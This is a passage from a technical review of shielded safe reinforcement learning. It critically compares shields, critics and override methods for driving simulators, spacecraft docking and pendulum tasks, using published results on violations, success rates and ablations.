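| Car, press a button | 3.58 | 3.78 | 2.64–3.35 |
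| Car, push an object | 1.14 | 0.99 | 1.01–1.48 |
| Car, drive in a circle | 2.57 | 1.74 | 0.93–1.49 |

The most striking improvement, from 13.38% to between 2.03% and 4.25%, did not depend on the shield, because the safety term alone achieved 2.15%. Adding the shield to the safety term lowered the violation rate in all four settings for two tasks, raised it in all four for three tasks, and gave mixed results for the other three. With three seeds, many of these differences could be noise. The PPO-Lag baseline also had an advantage, since it received the true values of the hidden parameters.

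Results with another base algorithm, RCPO, were also mixed. The combined method had a lower violation rate than RCPO alone in 19 of 32 comparisons and a higher one in 13. In nine of them, its rate exceeded 2%. Rates above 2% do not contradict the theorem, because the 2% bound holds only if a safe action is always available. But the 13 higher rates conflict with the paper's claim of consistent reductions in violations. Kwon and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear pattern across the four settings to prediction errors and to randomness in drawing candidates.

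The trained policies were then tested with more obstacles and with parameters outside the training range. The combined method consistently kept a good balance between high reward and few violations, while most of the baselines became erratic or lost much of their reward. These tests are better evidence for the method than the training results, though they also rest on three policies per setting.

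The shield made episodes take 5% to 45% longer to run. It ran its full check on 7% to 29% of steps and intervened on at most that many, since a check doesn't always change the action. The violation counts leave out the million steps that an already trained agent took to provide data for the neural model. On a real robot, any accidents during those steps would count too.

### When the shield cannot observe the state

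Hidden friction is an example of partial observability, where the agent's observations do not determine the state. Partial observability can be a problem even if the safety model is perfect. Carr, Jansen and colleagues computed shields for partially observable environments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2023). According to Galesloot and colleagues, these shields enforce rules about reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states, work with deep reinforcement learning, and require the designer to know the part of the environment relevant to safety.

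Under partial observability, a worst-case shield must track every state the agent might be in and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. Suppose a robot could be in either of two corridors that look the same. Only a left turn is safe in one, and only a right turn is safe in the other. No action is safe in both, so the shield must keep the robot from entering either corridor until it can tell them apart.

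When the state is uncertain, the shield has to track the set of states the robot could be in, which makes the computation much larger. An environment with 20 states has more than a million possible sets. If the model and the tracking are correct, the worst-case guarantee still holds from the first step of training, but the shield allows fewer actions. With learned dynamics, by contrast, the shield may mispredict what the robot will do even when the robot's position is known exactly.

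### A critic for whole manoeuvres

A critic learns the probability that each choice will turn out safely, without using simulation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) applies this to options, which are behaviours that last several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. The method starts from a small logic program that gives the probability that a single step is safe. A shield based only on this program would let a car drive toward a group of pedestrians until the step before it hits them.

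The safety of an option is the product of the safety of its steps, averaged over the ways it might unfold. The critic learns this value from experience. After each step from state $s$ to state $s'$, it moves its estimate for option $o$ toward

$$p(s,a)\,\big[\beta(s')+(1-\beta(s'))\,\hat P(s',o)\big],$$

where $p(s,a)$ is the safety of the step just taken, $\beta(s')$ is the probability that the option ends at $s'$, and $\hat P(s',o)$ is the critic's current estimate for the rest of the option.

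A simple example is a road of four cells with a pedestrian just beyond the last one. The critic stores its safety estimates in a table, starts them all at 0.5 and fully replaces an estimate each time it updates it. On the first drive, the car hits the pedestrian and the estimate for the last cell drops to 0. On the second, the estimate for the third cell drops to 0 because it depends on the fourth. The estimate for the first cell drops only after four collisions. A neural critic that replays stored experience can lower the earlier cells' estimates faster, but it also needs some unsafe experience to learn from.

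The shield multiplies the agent's preference for each option by the critic's safety estimate and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the agent's preferences for two options are equal and their estimated safety is 0.9 and 0.1, it picks the one rated 0.1 10% of the time. If both are rated 0.01, it picks each half the time. The shield therefore discourages dangerous options but does not strictly block them. Ascari and colleagues prove that the true safety value of every option exists and is unique if options have a maximum length, but the proof does not bound the critic's errors or the number of violations.

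The experiments tested the method on two city maps in LogiCity, a simulator of simplified urban traffic. During school hours, pedestrians block the shortest route. The large map also has a military zone that is always forbidden. On the smaller map, the vehicle has a 30% chance of repeating its previous move at each step, so it may fail to stop in time. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, and the results are averages over ten seeds. One critic learned from separately collected data before training started, and the other learned during training.

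Every agent learned to reach the goal on the small map. The pretrained critic reduced violations during training by 98% compared with a shield that checked single steps, and the critic that learned during training reduced them by 75%. The reductions were 99% and 80% compared with an agent that used options and an automatically adjusted penalty. In this second comparison, the critic that learned during training allowed about 20 times as many violations as the pretrained one, so about 95% of its violations came from having to learn what was dangerous.

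On the large map, the pretrained critic allowed almost no violations, and the critic that learned during training allowed 83% fewer than the agent with the adjusted penalty. That agent had 773 violations in its tuning runs, which suggests that the critic that learned during training still allowed roughly 130. In tuning runs with a fixed penalty, agents had about 140 violations but never learned to reach the goal. The single-step shield also had few violations on this map but failed the task. An agent can have few violations without making any progress, so violation counts are hard to interpret without task results.

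The near-zero counts exclude violations made while collecting data for the pretrained critic, which would have to be added if that collection happened on real streets. The test also assumed correct rules and perfect sensors. Ascari and colleagues counted violations only during training, with the shield on, so they did not test whether the agent depends on the shield. On the small map, learning the neural critic during training took 193 seconds per 100,000 steps, versus 109 seconds for an unshielded agent with the same options.

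## Driving simulators

In a 2017 preprint, Alshiekh and colleagues trained a toy car to drive around a block on a map of 480 by 480 pixels. The shield acted whenever the car came within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing when training ended. A fixed distance is enough in this test because the walls don't move, as long as the car can turn away within that distance. On a road, where obstacles move, the distance a car needs depends on its speed and on what the other drivers do next.

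Studies from 2025 and 2026 moved to simulated highways, where the agent overtakes, merges, exits or joins a convoy. In most of them, the designer wrote the safety check by hand, based on a distance or a time, and no theorem guarantees safety.

### Where the safety rule comes from

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, computed a highway shield in the same way as the gridworld shields. The agent can change lanes, accelerate, brake or do nothing. The safety specification requires a distance of 20 metres from other vehicles. The risk threshold is 0 and the lookahead is unlimited.

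| Version of the highway | Size of the shield's lookup table | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 0.1 seconds |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 0.7 seconds |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | under 2.7 seconds |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 50 seconds |

These times are short partly because the safety model tracks only one other vehicle on the two-lane road and two on the three-lane road. Each additional vehicle multiplies the number of states by the number of positions it can occupy, so a shield for dense traffic would take far longer.

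With a threshold of 0, the theorem rules out any violation in the model. In the largest version, however, the shielded agents crashed a few times during training, which Rieder and colleagues attribute to a safety model that did not match the simulator exactly. They had already found that the car's speed after a lane change depends on the action before it, and had added the previous action to the model's state. An exact model is hard to write even for this simple simulator, and it will be much harder to write for a real street.

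The proof also takes the 20 metres as given. A person chose that distance, and the software then worked out which actions respect it. Suppose two cars travel at 29 metres per second, the top speed in this environment, and can brake equally hard. The car behind covers 20 metres in 0.69 seconds, so it avoids a collision only if it starts braking within 0.69 seconds of the first.

A table of 232,216 entries is also hard for a person to check, so Rieder and colleagues translate their shields into small decision trees. For two lanes with variable speed, a nine-node tree sorts every state by how much danger the car is in. A hand-written check is readable from the start, which is an advantage if its author has thought of every case.

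*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a shield that checks each manoeuvre in a short simulation. The agent picks a manoeuvre twice a second, and a controller plans the steering and acceleration for it. Before the car moves, the shield has the controller simulate the manoeuvre five steps ahead, assuming that the other vehicles hold their speed. If a lane change would lead to a collision, the shield replaces it with braking. Li and colleagues offer a proof that this lowers the expected safety cost, but the proof assumes most of that conclusion by taking for granted that each replacement leads to lower costs than the original action.

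Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, start from a distance with a derivation behind it. If the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, the car behind must still be able to stop in time. When both can brake equally hard, the required gap is

$$d=v\,t_r+\frac{v^2-v_0^2}{2b},$$

where $v$ is the speed of the car behind, $v_0$ the speed of the car ahead, $t_r$ the reaction time and $b$ the braking deceleration. The shield checks such gaps to four vehicles, in front and behind, in the car's own lane and the next. A hand-written table then lists the permitted actions for each of the 16 possible results. If all four gaps are too small, it permits only holding the current speed. A worst-case shield would have kept the car from getting into that position, but the table comes with no such assurance.

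The simplest check is the time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. Yin, Kasmi and Farhi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic*, allow a lane change only if this time is at least 2 seconds for the vehicles ahead and behind in the new lane. For a change of speed, the minimum is 1 second.

These checks can give different results for the same situation. A car travelling at 29 m/s, 21 metres behind another at 20 m/s, has 2.3 seconds to a collision, so it passes the 2-second test. But with brakes of 6 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.125 seconds, as in Yan and colleagues' simulation, the formula requires a gap of about 40 metres. If both cars travel at 25 m/s only 5 metres apart, the time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing. This gap also satisfies the formula, which requires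 only 3.1 metres with a reaction time of 0.125 seconds but would require 25 metres with a reaction time of 1 second.

### Merging and overtaking in dense traffic

Li and colleagues trained agents with five random seeds to merge from a ramp into traffic moving at 17 to 27 m/s. A car at 20 m/s crosses the 70-metre merging zone in 3.5 seconds. Training lasted 500,000 steps in medium traffic, and each test covered 400 episodes. The agents learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards varied behaviour as well as success. The full method combines SAC with the shield, value estimates that use several steps of experience at a time, and a limit on the expected safety cost. Each cell below gives the results for high, medium and low traffic density.

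| Agent | Collisions (% of episodes) | Success (%) | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimization, no shield | 0.3 / 1.8 / 0.8 | 99.5 / 97.7 / 99.2 | 0.01 / 0.03 / 0.01 |
| SAC, no shield | 1.0 / 0.8 / 0.5 | 94.5 / 97.5 / 99.2 | 0.44 / 0.25 / 0.10 |
| SAC with cost limit | 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 97.2 / 97.3 / 99.3 | 0.23 / 0.13 / 0.04 |
| SAC with cost limit and shield | 1.0 / 0.8 / 0.3 | 98.3 / 98.8 / 98.9 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.02 |
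| Full method | 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 99.0 / 99.5 / 99.3 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.02 |

The paper's discussion gives the full method's collision rate in medium traffic as 0.05, or 2 collisions in 400 episodes. The correct rate is 0.005 (0.5%), as in the paper's table. The density labels also need care because the formula for the starting gaps, as printed, gives high-density traffic more space between vehicles than low-density traffic.

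The shield did not reduce collisions in these tests. The agent with only a cost limit crashed exactly as often as the full method, and adding the shield alone raised the collision rate at two densities and lowered it at one. A difference of 0.3 percentage points is about one collision in 400 episodes, so these results are not strong evidence in either direction. The safety cost fell sharply, but it penalizes predicted collisions, occupied lanes and pointless turns, which are largely the situations the shield is written to prevent. Success requires a cost below 0.5, so this overlap may also explain part of the higher success rate.

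A conventional planner that compares many candidate paths and uses no learning merged about 1 to 1.5 seconds sooner than the full method but crashed in 1.0% to 2.7% of episodes. Even at a crash rate of 0.5%, a commuter who merged twice a day would crash about once every 100 days.

Yan and colleagues used one framework for driving on two or three lanes, merging and exiting in CARLA, a three-dimensional driving simulator that models the vehicle's dynamics. The framework has eleven neural networks, and the first chooses among four actions: holding speed, accelerating, slowing and changing lanes. If the shield rejects its choice, a second network trained without that action proposes another. If the shield rejects that one too, a third network trained without either action makes a proposal. This resembles the ranked lists that Alshiekh and colleagues used, except that each proposal comes from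 a network specialized in the remaining actions.

One baseline uses an ordinary ranked list with the same rules for translating ramps and extra lanes into a two-lane problem. Another baseline is a deep Q-network without a shield. In the adversarial versions, a vehicle in the next lane may suddenly cut in when the agent comes close. The table shows the share of test episodes with a collision.

| Task | Eleven networks with shield | Ranked list with shield | No shield |
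|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.4% |
| Merging | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Exiting | 0.0% | 0.6% | 37.9% |
| Two lanes, adversarial | 7.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% |
| Merging, adversarial | 4.6% | 11.5% | 38.0% |
| Exiting, adversarial | 7.3% | 14.2% | 72.5% |

The unshielded agent is a weak baseline, since it crashed in nine out of ten two-lane episodes even though its top speed was only 10 m/s (36 km/h). The ranked list is a better comparison. In ordinary traffic it was almost as safe as the eleven networks, so the check itself seems to account for most of the improvement there. The extra networks helped more when other cars drove badly.

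On three lanes, the shielded agent averaged 7.34 m/s in ordinary traffic and had no collisions. With adversarial drivers, it slowed to 6.69 m/s and crashed in 13.4% of episodes. The paper nevertheless concludes that the framework remains collision-free during training and deployment. Its training records show no collisions for the six tasks in the table, even with adversarial drivers. This is hard to reconcile with the test results for the same tasks.

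Traffic density was less of a problem. The agents trained with 24 surrounding vehicles and were tested in traffic ranging from 8 vehicles with gaps of 20 to 30 metres to 44 vehicles with gaps of 5 to 10 metres. Over 100 episodes per condition on two lanes, safety stayed close to perfect and speed remained competitive. As a baseline, ten people drove the same scenarios on a moving virtual-reality platform, and their safety varied with density. The people did not drive the surrounding vehicles, so this "driver-in-the-loop" simulator did not test how the shield performs around human drivers.

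### Collisions turned into abandoned manoeuvres

Yin and colleagues count how often a shield blocks a dangerous lane change, leaving the car in its old lane. In their platoon-joining task, an automated car moves into a lane reserved for platoons, which are closely spaced convoys of automated vehicles, and joins the end of one. In the car's original lane, half the vehicles are automated and half imitate human drivers. The simulator is SUMO, which models the movements of individual vehicles in traffic.

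They trained agents with deep Q-learning, double deep Q-learning (which reduces overestimated action values) and proximal policy optimization. The table shows results from tests with the time-to-collision shield and 2,000 vehicles an hour in the platoon lane. Each cell gives the percentages of collisions, abandoned manoeuvres and successful joinings, in that order. The rest are other failures, such as joining in the wrong position.

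| Vehicles per hour in the mixed lane | Deep Q-learning | Double deep Q-learning | Proximal policy optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0; 6.1; 93.7 | 0.0; 2.8; 97.1 | 0.0; 5.2; 94.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.0; 6.5; 93.3 | 0.0; 3.4; 96.3 | 0.0; 3.5; 96.1 |
| 1,500 | 0.0; 7.0; 92.8 | 0.0; 3.6; 96.3 | 0.0; 2.8; 96.9 |
| 2,000 | 0.0; 8.3; 91.6 | 0.0; 4.3; 95.5 | 0.1; 2.8; 96.8 |

Collisions almost disappeared, and the car abandoned 2.8% to 8.3% of its attempts. Yin and colleagues explain that it now abandoned the attempts that had previously ended in collisions, along with a few merges that would have succeeded with less than 2 seconds to spare. They describe the result as a guarantee against collisions, but one cell in the results still shows a collision rate of 0.1%, and a time-to-collision rule cannot guarantee that collisions won't happen.

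When a penalty for risky manoeuvres replaced the shield, the agent trained by proximal policy optimization joined successfully in more than 97.5% of attempts and collided in fewer than 1%. Compared with the penalty, the shield therefore removed nearly all of the remaining collisions but reduced successful joinings by up to about three per hundred attempts. With the penalty, the other two algorithms' success rates dropped below 90% in this traffic, mostly because of failed joinings, so for them the shield improved both safety and success.

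Whether it is acceptable for the shield to prevent some successful joinings depends on how bad a collision is compared with a missed joining. The study's reward function subtracts 10,000 points for a collision and adds 100 for a successful joining. By that measure, preventing one collision offsets the loss of 100 successful joinings. A car that fails to join a platoon can also keep driving and try again.

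A car has limited time to merge or exit. In Yan and colleagues' tests in ordinary traffic, the shielded agent never collided, but it completed only 89.8% of merges and 80.2% of exits. The agent with the ranked list collided in 0.6% of episodes but completed only 50.2% of exits. A missed exit means a detour, but a missed merge can leave the car stopped at the end of a ramp beside fast traffic, which is dangerous and isn't counted in the collision rate.

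The completion rates also count some merges with collisions as successes. In adversarial merging, the agent with the ranked list completed 97.1% of its merges, but 11.5% of its episodes included a collision, so some episodes must have had both.

### Delayed observations

The braking formula multiplies reaction time by speed, so at 25 m/s, observations that arrive 0.2 seconds late add 5 metres to the distance a car needs. A shield that ignores this delay treats an old position as the current one, so it can allow a dangerous action even if its safety model is otherwise perfect.

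A car travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle needs 10 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s². If it chooses an action every half second, holding its speed for one more step takes another 5 metres, so a shield that assumes no delay allows this when the gap is at least 15 metres. But if the observation is half a second old and the car has held its speed since, the true gap is only 10 metres when the observed gap is 15. The shield lets the car continue for another step, which leaves 5 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s despite full braking.

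A delay-resilient shield stores the commands it allowed during the past half second, because the distance reading it requires depends on them. If the car held its speed, the shield requires a reading of at least 20 metres before it allows another step. If the car was braking, 13.75 metres is enough, because the car has covered less ground and is moving more slowly.

A pedestrian adds uncertainty, because the shield does not know what the pedestrian did in the meantime. *Towards Responsible AI*, Filip Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, treats the problem as a safety game under delay. Such a game can be solved by expanding the ordinary one:

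1. Each position in the expanded game consists of the last observed state and the actions taken since then. With a delay of $\delta$ steps, there are $\delta$ such actions.
2. The shield chooses the next action without seeing how the environment responded to the earlier ones. The environment then reveals the state that followed the last observed one.
3. The software marks the losing positions of the expanded game and derives the allowed actions, just as it does for a worst-case shield without delay.

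An allowed action must be safe in every state the car might currently be in, and it must leave a safe action available at the next step, when the shield will still be using old information. The marking in the third step ensures the second condition, so the shield may have to intervene well before a shield without delay would.

With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and a delay of $\delta$ steps, the expanded game has up to $|S|\cdot|A|^{\delta}$ positions. For 10,000 states and five actions, that is up to 1.25 million positions at a delay of three steps and 156 million at six. If the shield cannot win from a state at one delay, it cannot win from there at a longer one, because it would have even less information. The software can therefore reduce the work by solving the game for short delays first and discarding the lost states before moving to longer ones.

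A shield built for the longest expected delay also covers shorter ones, since it can wait before using an observation that arrives early. If an observation arrives later than the designer allowed for, the guarantee no longer holds. Designing for a longer maximum delay reduces that risk but blocks more actions on every ordinary trip.

A post-shield also has to decide which safe action to substitute. An action that only just preserves safety will probably lead to another intervention soon, particularly when the next observation is late. Cano Córdoba developed post-shields that choose the substitute by its effect on controllability or robustness, two measures of how good the system's position will be afterwards. He tested delay-resilient shields in a gridworld and then in CARLA, where they had to keep a car from colliding with other road users.

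The highway studies provide little evidence about delay. Yan and colleagues' agent received exact vehicle positions directly from the simulator. Yin and colleagues assume that information from nearby vehicles arrives in time. Their car decides only every half second to allow time for computing and communication, but their shield doesn't calculate how far the other vehicles move in that interval.

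### Simulated drivers and real ones

The vehicles around the agent in the merging study, and the simulated human drivers in the platoon study, follow the intelligent driver model. It sets a vehicle's acceleration as

$$\dot v=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_{\text{des}}}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],$$

where $a$ is the maximum acceleration, $v$ the current speed, $v_{\text{des}}$ the desired speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $s^*$ the gap the driver would like at that moment. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at its desired speed when the agent cuts in and leaves half the gap the driver wants. The first two terms cancel, and the vehicle brakes at $4a$ immediately. It does so every time, because the formula has no term for looking at a phone.

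Simulated drivers like these prevent some of the collisions that an agent's bad merges would otherwise cause, and the agent can learn to rely on this. A low collision rate is then partly due to the other drivers. Yin and colleagues add some random imperfection to their simulated drivers, which makes them less predictable but doesn't make them inattentive for seconds at a time.

In adversarial tests by Yan and colleagues, each vehicle could cut in at most once per episode, with a probability of 0, 1/27 or 1/9 depending on its driving style. These cut-ins raised the collision rate on three lanes from zero to 13.4%. Some of the crashes may have been unavoidable, since a car that swerves into its neighbour from close range leaves no time to react.

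If a worst-case shield's safety model assumes that any vehicle may change lanes at any moment, no position beside another car is safe, and the shield will almost never let the agent overtake. If the model assumes that other drivers obey the traffic rules, the agent can drive normally, but the safety guarantee no longer holds once someone breaks them. A designer has to choose between these models or estimate how often drivers break the rules, which requires data from real roads.

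The speeds in the CARLA study are also far below highway speeds. The surrounding cars started at 5 to 6 m/s, and the agent could detect vehicles up to 50 metres away. At the study's braking deceleration of 6 m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s stops within about 8 metres. A car travelling at 30 m/s needs 75 metres, so it could not stop in time for a stationary vehicle first detected 50 metres away.

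The tests also cover little driving. Yan and colleagues tested merging, exiting and three-lane driving in 1,000 episodes each, and an episode lasts at most 40 seconds, so a task without collisions represents at most about 11 hours of driving. If the episodes are independent, the $3/N$ rule still allows a collision rate of up to 0.3% per episode, or an average of one crash in less than four hours of driving, whereas most people drive for years without a crash.

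## Ablations and head-to-head comparisons of shielded training

Almost any shield looks good when compared with an unshielded car that crashes in nine out of ten episodes. To find out what the shield contributes, researchers use ablation studies, which remove or replace one part of a method and leave the rest unchanged, and head-to-head comparisons, in which several shields enforce the same rule. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents for an ablation of run-time assurance, partly because they had lost confidence in others' published comparisons.

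### Three ways to handicap the baseline

Hamilton and colleagues' distrust came from rerunning earlier studies with the original code. Some of these studies gave the safe agents easier starting conditions, some made the unshielded agents learn to continue after a crash, and some tuned only the safe method. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these practices.

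The objection to continuing an episode after a violation applies only if a real vehicle could not recover from the violation, whereas a vehicle that exceeds a speed limit can slow down. Ending the episode at a crash solves this problem but can make early failure score better. In the standard pendulum task, every step earns zero or less, so an agent that falls over early loses fewer points. Hamilton and colleagues therefore added 5 points to each step, which makes staying upright for 200 steps worth up to 1,000 points.

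It is unclear how much of the literature this finding affects, because the paper dates from 2022 and doesn't name the studies, count them or tabulate the corrected results. A handicapped baseline can exaggerate a shielded agent's advantage in learning and reward, but it doesn't affect a proof that the shield prevents violations.

In 2019, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues used the pendulum to show the advantage of safe learning over ordinary learning. With the same starting conditions and limits, and with episodes that end at a fall, Hamilton's unshielded agents averaged 983 to 987 points. Agents trained with an override scored 984 to 988 with it on, except those that recorded corrected actions. A shield therefore had almost no room to improve the final policy on this task.

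### Four overrides and five ways to train

Hamilton and colleagues tested two kinds of post-shield: replacement by a back-up controller, which they call "simplex", and projection, which they call an "active set-invariance filter".

Each has an explicit and an implicit version. In the explicit version, the designer writes the boundary of the safe set as a formula. In the implicit version, the software simulates the back-up controller from the predicted next state and accepts the state if the simulated path breaks no rule. The implicit version is easier to set up but takes more computation.

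The five training configurations were:

1. no override;
2. no override, with a penalty for violations;
3. an override without a penalty;
4. an override with a penalty for each intervention;
5. an override that records the corrected action as if the agent had chosen it.

The tasks were the pendulum and spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions. The pendulum had only the implicit replacement shield and no second configuration, which makes 8 combinations with the two learning algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). The docking tasks add 80 combinations. Ten seeds for each of the 88 combinations give 880 agents.

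In the docking tasks, the craft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target and has to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 m/s. The main safety rule is a speed limit that falls with the distance $d$:

$$v\le 0.2+0.002\,d$$

At 20 metres the speed limit is about 0.24 m/s. A craft can stay within the speed limit and still arrive too fast to dock, so even an override that enforces the limit perfectly does not ensure successful docking.

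### Switching the override off

The table shows final test results for PPO in two-dimensional docking, with 100 episodes per agent. Each cell gives the share of successful dockings with the override on, the share with it off, and the average number of violations per episode with it off.

| Override method | No override, no penalty | No override, penalty | Override, no penalty | Override, penalty |
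|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit replacement | 60%; 47%; 132 | 67%; 68%; 1.1 | 85%; 83%; 155 | 88%; 89%; 1.2 |
| Implicit replacement | 73%; 27%; 144 | 91%; 93%; 1.0 | 92%; 34%; 148 | 73%; 46%; 148 |
| Explicit projection | 61%; 37%; 126 | 68%; 69%; 1.2 | 96%; 23%; 127 | 93%; 80%; 153 |
| Implicit projection | 49%; 20%; 144 | 78%; 76%; 1.0 | 96%; 19%; 115 | 95%; 77%; 156 |

Agents trained without a penalty relied on the override to brake. Those trained with explicit projection averaged 327 steps per episode with the override on and 137 with it off. A craft that starts 100 metres away and obeys the speed limit needs about 250 one-second steps, so these agents were flying far too fast without the override.

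The success rate alone can hide an agent's dependence on the shield. Agents trained with explicit replacement and no penalty docked almost as often without the override (83%) as with it (85%), but without it they broke the speed limit on about two thirds of their steps. Agents that also trained with a penalty broke it about once in 565 steps.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents always risk becoming dependent on the override, and that the random seed determines which ones do. They count an agent as dependent if its return and success drop sharply when the override is switched off. But by that test, many agents that never trained with an override would also count as dependent. In the second row of the table, their success rate falls from 73% to 27%.

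A better test compares differently trained agents with the override off. Agents trained with only the penalty docked in 93% of episodes, compared with 34% for those trained with only the override and 27% for those trained with neither. Training with the override therefore did not make the policy worse than ordinary training would have, but the agents did not learn the speed limit from it, whereas they learned it very well from the penalty.

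The first two result columns also show how much results vary by chance, because no override was active during that training and each row therefore repeats the same experiment. The success rate with the override off ranged from 20% to 47% without a penalty and from 68% to 93% with one. Unless the batches differed in some way that the paper does not describe, averages over ten agents can differ by about 25 percentage points by chance. The difference between about 1 and about 150 violations per episode is far too large to be due to chance.

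### Why explicit replacement taught the most

Agents trained with explicit replacement and a penalty docked reliably and kept to the limit by themselves. In three dimensions, they docked in 93% of episodes whether the override was on or off, and averaged one violation when it was off. Hamilton and colleagues recommend explicit replacement with a penalty as the best override for training. They think it works because replacement intervenes only at the last moment, which leaves the agent free to explore and gives it more varied data. Projection corrects the agent earlier, so the agent succeeded sooner but learned less.

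Another possible explanation is the difference in penalty sizes. An agent lost at least 0.1 points for each step above the speed limit, but only 0.001 for each intervention. If an override prevents all speeding, the agent receives only the smaller penalty. An agent that relied on explicit projection 199 times in an episode lost just 0.2 points out of a return of about 2.

The explicit replacement shield apparently did not prevent all speeding. With this shield on, agents that had trained without a penalty averaged −22.5 points in two-dimensional docking. Crashing, drifting away and being corrected at every step could together subtract only about 3 points, so the rest must have come from speeding penalties. One penalty of 0.1 for each of the 242 interventions would account for it, which suggests that the craft was slightly over the speed limit whenever the override was active.

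Implicit replacement shows the same pattern. In two dimensions it held the limit (comparable return +2.0), yet agents trained with the intervention penalty still averaged 148 violations once the override was off. In three dimensions it did not hold the limit (−33.3), and agents trained with the penalty averaged 1.2 violations. The best override for learning may therefore have been the one that exposed the agent to the real penalty. Hamilton and colleagues left the size of the penalty to future work, so their data cannot settle the question.

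Implicit projection failed in three dimensions. It intervened on nearly every step, and the three configurations trained with it had identical average returns with the override on, which means the override alone was controlling the craft. For agents trained with only a penalty, it reduced the success rate from 80% to 3%.

The ablation favours reward design over safe exploration. PPO agents with a penalty and no override docked in 68% to 93% of episodes across the eight docking batches, with about one violation per episode. Agents with an override and no penalty never combined success with so few violations. However, these results concern only the finished policy. An agent that learns from penalties has to break the rule during training, so training on a real spacecraft still requires an override.

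Hamilton and colleagues also conclude that PPO benefits more from an override than SAC. PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns from actions its current policy has just chosen, whereas SAC is off-policy and reuses older experience. The docking results are weak evidence for this, because SAC's success rates were mostly below 5% and the rewards had been set with PPO in mind.

### Replacement, projection and masking under one safety rule

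Hamilton's overrides differ both in where they place the boundary of the safe set and in how they correct an action. Krasowski and colleagues gave every shield in their benchmark the same safe set, which removed the first difference. They also added continuous and discrete masking, the two forms of the pre-shield.

Suppose an agent sends one motor command between −10 and 10, only commands from −4 to 4 are currently safe, and the agent chooses 8.

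- Replacement executes a safe command that need not be related to 8. The shield can draw one at random from the range −4 to 4 or take the command of a back-up controller.
- Projection executes 4, the safe command closest to 8. All commands from 4 to 10 become 4, so the agent tries commands on the boundary of the safe range far more often than commands inside it.
- Masking shrinks the agent's whole range to fit the safe one. A choice of 8 becomes 3.2, and a choice of 3, which was already safe, becomes 1.2.

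With a finite list of actions, masking is simpler. The shield sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi_{\text{mask}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'\,\text{safe}}\pi(a'\mid s)}\quad\text{for safe } a.$$

Krasowski and colleagues devised the continuous version because they found no existing one. It requires the safe set to be a box with the same centre as the full range of commands. If the true safe set has another shape, the box must fit inside it, and the agent loses the safe commands outside the box.

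The study tested the shields on a pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and must hover at one point despite random disturbances. From every state in the safe set, some command keeps the system in the set under any disturbance up to a fixed maximum. Before each step, the shield calculates all states that the command could lead to and accepts the command only if they are all in the safe set. The study covered five algorithms (SAC, deep Q-networks, TD3, and PPO in a discrete and a continuous version) with ten seeds each.

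No shielded agent broke the rule, as the proof guarantees. The unshielded agents broke it during training and sometimes still did after their rewards had levelled off. Averaged over the algorithms, replacing unsafe commands with randomly drawn safe ones earned more reward on the quadrotor than projection or masking, and it altered a much smaller share of steps than projection did. Shielded agents started with higher rewards than unshielded ones and converged about as fast or faster.

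Projection's weakness probably comes from choosing commands that only just preserve safety. Such a command tends to leave the quadrotor in a state with few safe commands, and several corrections in a row can leave it with hardly any. Small rounding errors also sometimes made the search for the closest safe command fail, so projection needed a backup. Masking did well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the quadrotor.

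Other comparisons that Krasowski and colleagues cite do not produce a single ranking. Brosowsky and colleagues (2021) found that masking converged slightly faster than projection in a car-following task. In a driving study by Wang (2022), masking reached the goal less often than projection, but the masked agent had only three actions. Ceusters and colleagues (2023) got better results in controlling an energy system with a back-up controller than with random safe actions. Replacement seems a good first choice because it is simple, but the shape of the safe set and the available actions may change the ranking.

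Both of the benchmark's tasks also require the agent to stay near a resting point well inside the safe set. Safety and reward rarely conflict there, so any loss of reward should be small. Racing or driving through traffic would be a harder test.

### Recording a corrected action

After the shield corrects an action, the learning algorithm must record what happened, which it can do in four ways. In this example, the agent proposes action 8, the shield executes action 4, and the environment returns a reward $r$.

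| Method | Action recorded | Reward recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 8 | $r$ |
| Penalty | 8 | $r$ minus a penalty |
| Safe action | 4 | $r$ |
| Both | 8, and separately 4 | $r$ minus a penalty for 8, and $r$ for 4 |

In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, the penalty method gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions with both replacement and projection. It also earned more than the average unshielded agent, and a small constant penalty was enough. The naive method did significantly worse with projection than with replacement. Recording the safe action, either alone or alongside the agent's original action, helped with projection but lowered performance with replacement.

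Hamilton's results for the penalty are similar, but those for recording the corrected action are worse. PPO agents that recorded it almost never docked. On the pendulum, they scored 851 with the override on, while every other PPO configuration scored about 988. With the override off, they scored 307 and fell over after 65 steps on average.

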